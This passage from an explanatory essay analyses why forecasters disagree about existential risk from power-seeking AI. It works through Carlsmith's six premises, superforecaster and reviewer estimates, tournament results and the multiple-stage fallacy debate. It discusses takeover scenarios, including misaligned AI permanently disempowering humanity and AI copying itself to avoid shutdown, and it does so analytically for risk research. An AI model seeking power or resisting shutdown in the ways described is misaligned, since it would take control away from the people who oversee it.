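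People can also reach similar totals for different reasons. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both gave 2%. Wallace thought the systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070, partly because developers might have to understand an AI's goals before they could build such a system. The anonymous reviewer was 90% sure the systems would be feasible, but expected warning shots to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. A breakthrough in AI capabilities should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a lot and the anonymous reviewer's hardly at all.

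### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. They first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another's views. The headline figures, shown here beside Carlsmith's, are the medians of everyone's last forecasts in May 2023.

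| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Effect on the superforecasters' product | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | × 1.23 | +0.30 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | × 1.13 | +0.17 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | × 1.45 | +0.54 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | ÷ 2.6 | −1.38 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | ÷ 8 | −3.00 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | ÷ 2.4 | −1.25 |
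| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.21% | ÷ 25 | −4.62 |

The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. They think it is about twice as likely that people can build these systems, want them, and find safe ones much harder to build. They are more optimistic on the last three, giving them a combined probability about 49 times lower than his, so their product for all six premises is about 25 times lower.

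When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1% rather than 0.21%, which makes the overall disagreement fivefold. On separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200.

### How much of the gap belongs to each premise?

Premise 5 lowers the superforecasters' product by a factor of 8, and the last three premises together lower it by a factor of 49. Because the three factors (2.6, 8 and 2.4) multiply to give 49, dividing one of them by 49 doesn't give that premise's share of the superforecasters' extra optimism, so premise 5's share isn't 8/49, or about 16%.

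We can measure each premise's share of the superforecasters' optimism by counting doublings, which add when factors multiply. Multiplying by 4 is two doublings and multiplying by 8 is three, so doing both is five doublings, or a factor of 32. The number of doublings in a factor is its logarithm to base 2, and any other base would give the same shares. The superforecasters' optimism on the last three premises comes to 5.63 doublings. Premise 5 accounts for 3 of them, or 53%, premise 4 for 25%, and premise 6 for 22%.

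If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 and kept their other answers, the product of their probabilities would rise from 0.21% to 1.7%. Adopting only his answer to premise 6 would raise it to 0.5%, and adopting only his answers to the first three premises would lower it to 0.1%.

Another pair of people can disagree most about a quite different premise. Eli Lifland gives all six premises a higher probability than Ben Garfinkel does, and the product of Lifland's probabilities is 74 times Garfinkel's.

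| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Doublings | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 1.12 | 18% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 2.32 | 37% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 1.42 | 23% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.34 | 5% |

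Premise 3 accounts for the largest share of the disagreement here. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel called instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He was wary of treating alignment as a matter of giving a system the right "objectives", and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. However, Carlsmith's explanation of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views the most.

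Eight reviewers other than Thorstad gave a probability for every premise, which makes 28 pairs of reviewers. Averaged over these pairs, with more weight on pairs that disagree more, premises 3 and 5 each account for 25% of the disagreement, premise 1 for 20%, premise 4 for 17%, premise 6 for 11% and premise 2 for only 2%. Including Thorstad would raise the combined share of premises 3 and 5 to more than four-fifths.

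The line between premises 4 and 5 is less meaningful than these figures suggest, because similar optimism can lower the estimate for either premise. The first anonymous reviewer gave 10% and 90% for the two premises, and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%. Multiplying each pair gives the chance of permanent disempowerment given the first three premises, which is 9% for the first reviewer and 13% for Aschenbrenner. Both expect people to correct the problem, the first reviewer before the trillion-dollar failure and Aschenbrenner after it. The same chance is 26% for Carlsmith, and the superforecasters' medians imply about 1%. Whether society would correct the problem at any stage is therefore the biggest disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

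### Disagreements about facts and about values

Unlike the other premises, premise 6 depends on people's values as well as their predictions. Suppose two people agree that, after a takeover, there is a 50% chance that the AI systems pursue things nobody would value and a 50% chance that they build a flourishing civilisation of digital minds in which humans decide nothing. One cares only about how much flourishing there is, and gives premise 6 a probability of 50%. The other thinks that humans losing the power to choose the future is a catastrophe in either case, and gives it 100%. If they agree on the other premises, their totals differ by a factor of two, and evidence about AI can't settle which of them is right.

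Most real disagreements about the premise mix facts and values. Aschenbrenner's 50% rests partly on the prediction that systems which escape correction will have only subtly wrong values, and partly on the moral view that those values might be better than ours. Tarsney, who gave 80%, thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans ought to hand over power but wouldn't do so willingly. Carlsmith considers the premise largely an ethical question, which is one reason he doesn't defer to the superforecasters' 40%.

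Someone who counts every permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe must put premise 6 at 100%. On that definition, the superforecasters' product rises to 0.5%. If we leave premise 6 out of both estimates, the gap between them falls from 25-fold to about 10-fold, so most of it would remain even if everyone agreed completely about values.

The definition of disempowerment also affects the probability people give premise 5. Garfinkel found it hard to give one because he wasn't sure which outcomes would count. Carlsmith replied that he meant to include not only death and imprisonment, but also futures in which people aren't persecuted but lack resources and opportunities, especially on the cosmic scale that humanity might otherwise have reached. A reader who counts only death and imprisonment will probably give premise 5 a lower probability than Carlsmith did, even if they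 expect the same future.

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman podcast interviews between 2018 and 2026, then split each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and found about 7,500 pairs that contradicted each other. They then used the models to identify the "root" disagreements in each of these pairs, those that would remain even if the speakers settled another one.

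About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. These questions are close to Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5.

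The 11% may understate the moral disagreement in the wider debate. If both speakers are talking about extinction, they never discuss whether a world run by AI could be good. The models also supplied premises that speakers left unstated, including over 40% of the premises about values, and people might supply different ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check didn't cover the later step of deciding which disagreements were roots.

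### Does uncertainty about the premises lower the risk?

If reviewers can't agree whether premise 3 is 15% or 80%, a reader may be just as unsure. The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that taking such uncertainty seriously lowers the best estimate of the risk to about 1.6%. Its author, who comes from health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that someone invents AGI and set no deadline. The average answers, from strong incentives to existential catastrophe, were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. (The 62.5% is for an added step, that nobody deliberately tells the AGI to do something catastrophic.)

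The essay then applies a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how many alien civilisations there are. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. The results are lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product very low, and no high answer can offset it, since even 100% leaves the product unchanged. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results (the 5,000th root of their product).

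As a smaller example, suppose there are two premises, each equally likely to deserve a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible combinations are equally likely, and their products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The ordinary average of these products is 25%, and their geometric mean is 9%.

The ordinary average is the probability of catastrophe. In 400 possible worlds, 100 of each kind, the expected number of catastrophes is 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, or a quarter of them. This equals 50% × 50%, the product of the two premises' averages, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Since the essay's method picks the six answers independently, the ordinary average of its simulations must be close to 18.7%, however uncertain the respondents are. The essay grants that the ordinary average stays near the usual estimates, and the drop to 1.6% comes entirely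 from using a different kind of average.

That choice breaks the rule that a person's credences must sum to one. In the small example, the four chances of survival are 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%, and their geometric mean is about 63%. Someone who used geometric means for both outcomes would give 9% to catastrophe and 63% to survival, which add up to only 72%. The essay compares relying on the average risk to making trousers for people with 1.97 legs, the human average. But a bettor who doesn't know which world is real needs the average risk across all the possible worlds.

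Picking the answers independently also leaves out the correlation between them, since people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. For the eight Carlsmith reviewers discussed above, averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying gives 7.8%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging gives 12.6%.

The essay's case for research is stronger. If about half of the plausible combinations give a low risk and a few give a very high one, finding out which is correct is valuable. The essay concludes that the most useful question is whether people could contain a misaligned AI (premise 5). The 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert gave this premise an average of 75.9%, against 57.0% for the full group. That difference accounts for about 62% of the gap between the two groups' totals, measured on a logarithmic scale.

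### When the two sides look for the crux together

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried several times to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. Hadshar describes its 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it, so most of the gap isn't about when AGI will arrive. One of the main disputes in the tournament was whether AI would have any practical way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed out, for instance, that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would gain little by hunting them down.

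In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the questions that divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups stayed far apart even though the median sceptic put in 80 hours and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

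They did not disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The main points of disagreement were:

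- how long it will take for AI to become far better than people at everything that matters;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human would still be hard for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

Apart from the first, these correspond roughly to Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5, the ones that also divided his reviewers. Both groups also saw serious danger in the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. When forecasts stop at 2100, a disagreement about how soon the danger will arrive can therefore look like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

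The participants also differed in how they reasoned. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans. Someone who distrusts long arguments may give every premise a slightly lower probability, so their objection won't show up at any particular step.

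A good crux is a question that will be answered soon and whose answer would change both sides' views. One of the best that the Forecasting Research Institute identified was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

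The institute has also tested a way to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would significantly change their estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of extinction risk.

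McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its "value of information", which depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance, and would raise this to 5% after some event with a 10% chance of happening. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster should go down to about 0.56%, because 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%. A question about a shocking but almost impossible event has little value, because the answer will nearly always leave the forecast about where it was.

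Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025), though with only eight forecasters the exact multiple means little. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It had only 6.3% of the value of knowing whether AI would cause extinction, and the best website question had 0.3%. Experts tended to value questions about alignment, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm, so evidence that changes one group's views may not change the other's.

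### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave only a 2% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period.

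A catastrophe of that size would also count as a harm event, so these medians suggest about a 3% chance of the catastrophe given the harm event (2/62). Medians of different questions don't have to fit together exactly, and an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failure. But the pattern resembles the superforecasters' 2023 answers. Most forecasters expect AI to do serious harm but to stop well short of the worst outcomes. The panel's explanations reflect the same dispute, since some members expected warning events to lead to protective rules before the death toll got that high.

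Experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. This fits Carlsmith's argument, in which the later premises depend on when premise 1 comes true.

The institute now also asks AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median of 6% for the same kind of catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, with individual answers ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts deserve some attention because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but neither models nor people have a track record on questions this far ahead.

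The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025. On AI, however, the superforecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

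The superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to raise their estimates, but it applies most directly to premise 1, where they already gave 80%. Raising that to 100% would multiply the product of their estimates by only 1.25. Their largest disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether people could regain control after a disaster. Being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't show that they are wrong about that, unless the speed is what would make recovery impossible.

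## Does multiplying the premises make the risk look too small?

When asked directly for the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, the superforecasters gave a number about five times as high as the product of their answers for the individual premises. Critics of decomposition think such gaps are typical and that the product is usually the less reliable number.

The critics accept that, by the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities gives the exact probability that all the premises are true, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. But they doubt that people can estimate such probabilities, and they suspect that some of the risk comes from scenarios the premises don't cover.

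### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass, from the early free-for-all to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74%.

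Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), used this forecast to illustrate three mistakes:

- People don't update enough on the earlier stages. Silver had to imagine a Trump who had already won through to March, and Yudkowsky suspects that he pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead. Even someone who knows the rule tends to update less on an imagined victory than on a real one.
- People avoid extreme numbers. The markets' 74% corresponds to about 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. Someone who never goes above 90% can give at most 53% to an outcome with six stages, and at most 12% to one with twenty. A sceptic who wants a low total therefore has a reason to list more stages.
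- People overlook other routes. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later encyclopedia entry, notes that Trump gathered so many delegates that the convention fight never took place. He won without needing the sixth stage.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. By March, market prices also reflected much more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages, such as which rivals had dropped out. The 74% is therefore an imperfect measure of what Silver should have estimated in August. Replacing Silver's last two stages with 74% raises his total only from 1.6% to 4.6%.

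Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way. His three points don't support that, because each describes a correctable mistake in choosing the probabilities or the list of stages. Some commenters on his post also disliked the word "fallacy", since it lets a critic dismiss an estimate just for having stages, without finding an error in it.

### Premises with a common cause

Failing to update can have a large effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in a fragile world and a 30% chance in a sturdy one, and the premises are independent within either kind of world.

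Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each premise, taken alone, a probability of 60%. Multiplying six 60s gives 4.7%. But the probability that all six are true is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.266

or 26.6%, nearly six times as much. The table shows what the correct conditional probabilities would have been.

| Premise | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier premises | Probability of this premise, given the earlier ones | All premises so far are true |
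|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

Each premise that comes true is evidence that the world is fragile, which makes the next one more likely. Someone who updates in the right direction at every step, but moves only half as far from 60% as they should, still gets 12%, which is less than half the correct answer.

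If six premises each have a probability of 60%, the probability that they are all true could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound is the smallest of the premises' probabilities, and it is correct if all six are true in exactly the same possible futures. The lower bound is the minimum from Adams's theorem. It is zero here because the six improbabilities of 40% add up to more than 100%, and it is correct if at least one premise fails in every future.

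Carlsmith's six premises may be less closely linked than the ones in this example. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* says that some of the main variables seem largely unconnected in the world itself. For instance, how hard alignment is has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments react. The strongest link it identifies is in the evidence: if pessimists like Yudkowsky turn out to be right about one premise, we should trust them more about the next. This kind of link matters just as much for someone's credences as a physical one.

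How much it matters depends on how far apart the rival views' probabilities for the earlier premises are. Soares's quick answers for all six of Carlsmith's premises are far from the superforecasters' answers. Suppose a reader thinks Soares and the superforecasters are equally likely to have the right numbers.

| Premise | Soares | Superforecasters | Simple average | Correct figure, given the earlier premises |
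|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 2. Incentives | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 90% | 58% | 74% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 95% | 5% | 50% | 84% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 100% | 40% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Product | 69% | 0.2% | 12% | 35% |

This reader should put the risk at 35%, but multiplying the simple averages gives 12%. Almost all of the difference comes from the last three premises. Both sides expected the first two to come true, so if they do, the reader's confidence in Soares rises only from 50% to 54%. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a weak reason to adopt a pessimist's view of the later premises. A trillion-dollar failure would be a much stronger reason, raising the reader's confidence in Soares from 65% to 87%.

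The effect is smaller for someone who is torn between less extreme views, like those of Carlsmith's other reviewers.

Premises can also overlap by definition. *AI Survival Stories* lists four ways for humanity to survive, and *What are the odds?* (2025) considers the case where each has a 50% chance of working when the one before it has failed. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But aligning an AI is one way of overseeing it. Once alignment has failed, oversight has fewer ways to succeed, so it can't still have a 50% chance. If its chance falls to 25%, for example, the probability of catastrophe rises to 9.4%.

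### Why a longer list can mean a lower number

Soares argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain about every step of an argument will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, whatever the argument is about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

He expected the same bias in himself, so he tried both of Carlsmith's lists of premises. His probabilities multiply to 77% on the three-premise list and 69% on the six-premise list. He thinks even 77% is probably too low.

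Some of this gap comes from rounding. Soares gave probabilities to the nearest 5%, so the highest he could give without claiming certainty was 95%. He gave 95% to the last premise of the short list, which covers everything that happens after developers build the dangerous systems. The long list divides this into three premises, and he gave them 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%. To stay at 95%, he would have needed 97.5% for each of the first two. The rest of the gap comes from an inconsistency, because he gave the alignment premise 95% in the short list and 90% in the long one, although both versions make the same claim for someone who is certain that there will be strong incentives.

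Carlsmith's answers don't fit the 1 in 2ⁿ pattern. His total for three premises is slightly lower than his total for six, because he gave lower probabilities when there were fewer steps. This is only weak evidence against Soares, since Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried to make his versions agree. A fairer test would give the two lists to different people, as psychologists do when they study whether "unpacking" a question into parts changes the answers.

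A comment on the reviews of Carlsmith's report argues that people should be more willing to assign premises very high probabilities. Leaving a premise off the list has the same effect as giving it 100%. If someone added ten premises as obvious as "the universe doesn't collapse first", and modesty kept people from giving any of them more than 99%, the estimated risk would fall by about a tenth. It makes little sense to object to 99.9% for a listed premise while accepting countless unstated premises at 100%.

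### Multiplied against direct estimates

If multiplying makes people's estimates too low, their products should be lower than the estimates they make in other ways. Carlsmith (2021) reports in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy to its survey of the 21 superforecasters. In the comments on the same post, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo discussed the gaps between their own products and their other estimates.

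| Forecaster | Premises multiplied | Other estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.21% | 1%, asked directly | 4.8 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "a couple percent", expected before multiplying | about 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, overall | 1.5 |
| Soares | 69% | 77%, with three premises | 1.1 |

All four gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Garfinkel was surprised by how small the product was and sympathetic to the idea that having so many premises had biased it downwards. Carlsmith replied that he was too. Most of the other reviewers' totals match their products, but we can learn little from that, because they may have calculated the totals by multiplying.

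Small errors in the probability of each premise are enough to explain the gaps. Kokotajlo's six answers have a geometric mean of about 87%, and a mean of about 93% would give his overall 65%. He himself attributes the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. But if he thinks his probabilities for the premises are too low, he could raise them and see which step he had underestimated.

Another possible explanation is that the superforecasters' 0.21% is a product of medians, which need not match anybody's view. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 20%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. The median answer to each question is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. All three forecasters are consistent, yet the median of their products is more than four times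 the product of their medians.

An overall estimate may also include outcomes that the premises leave out. Lifland's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, including the kinds that those premises exclude. The two numbers are consistent because they describe different events.

Finally, the direct estimate may be the wrong one. Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.2% and 1%, and 1% is a natural thing to say when something seems very unlikely. Garfinkel's "couple percent" was a guess about what his answers would come to. We need evidence beyond the gap itself to tell which of the two estimates is better.

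### Can people condition well enough?

Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. Kaufman had listed everything that had to go right and multiplied the probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had explained in a footnote that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had also tried to imagine the world at each step. For instance, he thought a simulation of his brain was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because any society that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He admitted that updating on imagined events is really hard.

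A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used the same list to show how hard it is. By Kaufman's figures, the chance that someone's body would be frozen properly and stay frozen was only about 3%. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that someone had developed the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to trace connections like this through about 30 steps.

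Kaufman defends the method partly by pointing to online shops, which use it successfully to predict how many visitors will buy something. If 200 of every 1,000 visitors put an item in their basket and 50 of those 200 pay, the shop multiplies 20% by 25% and gets 5%. This shows that the method works when someone has measured the conditional probabilities, as the shop did by counting how many people with an item in their basket went on to pay. Forecasters can't count worlds in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so they have to imagine them. Kaufman's other argument, that writing down the steps reminds people of things that could go wrong, applies better to AI forecasts. People tend to forget those things when they picture a plan going smoothly.

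Bentham's Bulldog, whose five stages gave a 2.6% risk, anticipated the objection. Harms quotes him as saying that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts because they don't multiply at all. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who passes the first three stages will very likely pass the rest, while misaligned AI is far from guaranteed to kill everyone, even if there are no warning shots.

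Harms answers that saying you have conditioned the probabilities doesn't protect you from underestimating the risk, and objects to Bentham's Bulldog's advice to take "the outside view on each step". An outside view is a general reason for doubt, such as the poor record of dramatic predictions, and applying it at every step counts it many times. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the whole story about AI is mistaken for a reason no premise mentions. They should multiply their estimate by 0.8 once. If they instead multiply the probability of each of six premises by 0.8, they multiply the estimate by 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and the result is about a third of what it should be.

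Carlsmith's estimates are open to this mistake because he tried to include his general doubts about the argument in them. An easy way to avoid it is to leave those doubts out of the estimates and account for them in a separate premise.

### How much risk lies outside the list?

Even careful conditioning doesn't account for risk from routes that the premises leave out. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubts that his list omits much of the risk from misaligned power-seeking. He thinks that almost any story in which AI systems take over includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. The premise that systems able to plan and understand power are feasible is also hard to drop, because a system without these abilities has no reason to seek power.

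The premises about incentives and alignment are therefore the most likely to be false in a catastrophe. For instance, people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or they might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. Carlsmith didn't think such cases made up close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would be only twice his product, or about 10%, so omitted routes of this kind can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. The routes Carlsmith excluded on purpose, such as misuse, could add much more to the risk.

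Shortening the list of premises would reduce the temptation to choose middling numbers, but it would also hide some steps, and Soares doesn't think it is enough. He would rather compare the list with one of everything that survival requires, where the same habit would make the risk look larger.

### When the product is too high

The connections between premises don't always raise the risk. If Wallace is right that developers may have to understand an AI's goals before they can build an APS system, then premise 1 being true makes premise 3 less likely, because developers who understand a system's goals will find it easier to make safe. Someone who estimated the two premises separately and multiplied the results would overestimate the risk.

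A change to the earlier example shows this. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds the first three premises have a 90% chance each and the last three have a 30% chance each, and that in the other half these chances are swapped. Each premise alone still has a probability of 60%, and multiplying still gives 4.7%. But the probability that all six are true is 0.9³ × 0.3³ in both kinds of world, or about 2%.

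Some premises could make others either more or less likely. A trillion-dollar failure would be evidence that society is bad at controlling AI, which makes premise 5 more likely, but it would also frighten governments into action, which has the opposite effect. Someone who forgot to condition on premise 4 could therefore have put the probability of premise 5 too high or too low, and they can't work out which from the rule that people should update more.

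*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite problem, which affects lists of ways for something to happen. Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. If the routes are independent, the probability of at least one happening is 40%, and with twenty routes it is 64%. If the ten routes only ever happen together, perhaps because they all depend on alignment failing, the probability is 5%.

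## Does splitting a question into parts change the answers people give?

Soares thinks a long list of premises pulls estimates down, and a long list of routes to catastrophe may push them up. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, illnesses and politics. They found that people, including experts, give different probabilities for the same event depending on how it is described.

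### A story can seem more likely than its ending

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

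The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean "plausible", so Tversky and Kahneman tested both possibilities. They gave hospital doctors a similar problem about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 doctors they asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. In another test, which didn't use the word "probable", students bet on sequences of dice rolls. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose a sequence that was identical to another option except for an extra roll at the start, which could only make it harder to win.

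The result that matters most for AI came from 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events happening can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

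Causal links seem to make such stories convincing. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, only 29% made the mistake. The steps of the AI argument are closely linked in this way, so people who read the whole story and give it a single probability may well set it too high. Yudkowsky, who objects to long lists of stages, also warns of this error in his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

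The conjunction fallacy affects people who judge a story as a whole. Someone who estimates each step and multiplies can't commit it, because the product is never higher than the probability of any step. Carlsmith's six premises could therefore make catastrophe seem more likely to readers who don't multiply the probabilities, and less likely to readers who make mistakes when they do.

### People don't miss what isn't on the list

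*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published two years earlier. They showed students a fault tree (a diagram of the things that can go wrong in a system) for a car that won't start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three branches missing. Every tree had a branch for "all other problems".

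| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Pruned tree 1 (29 people) | Pruned tree 2 (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
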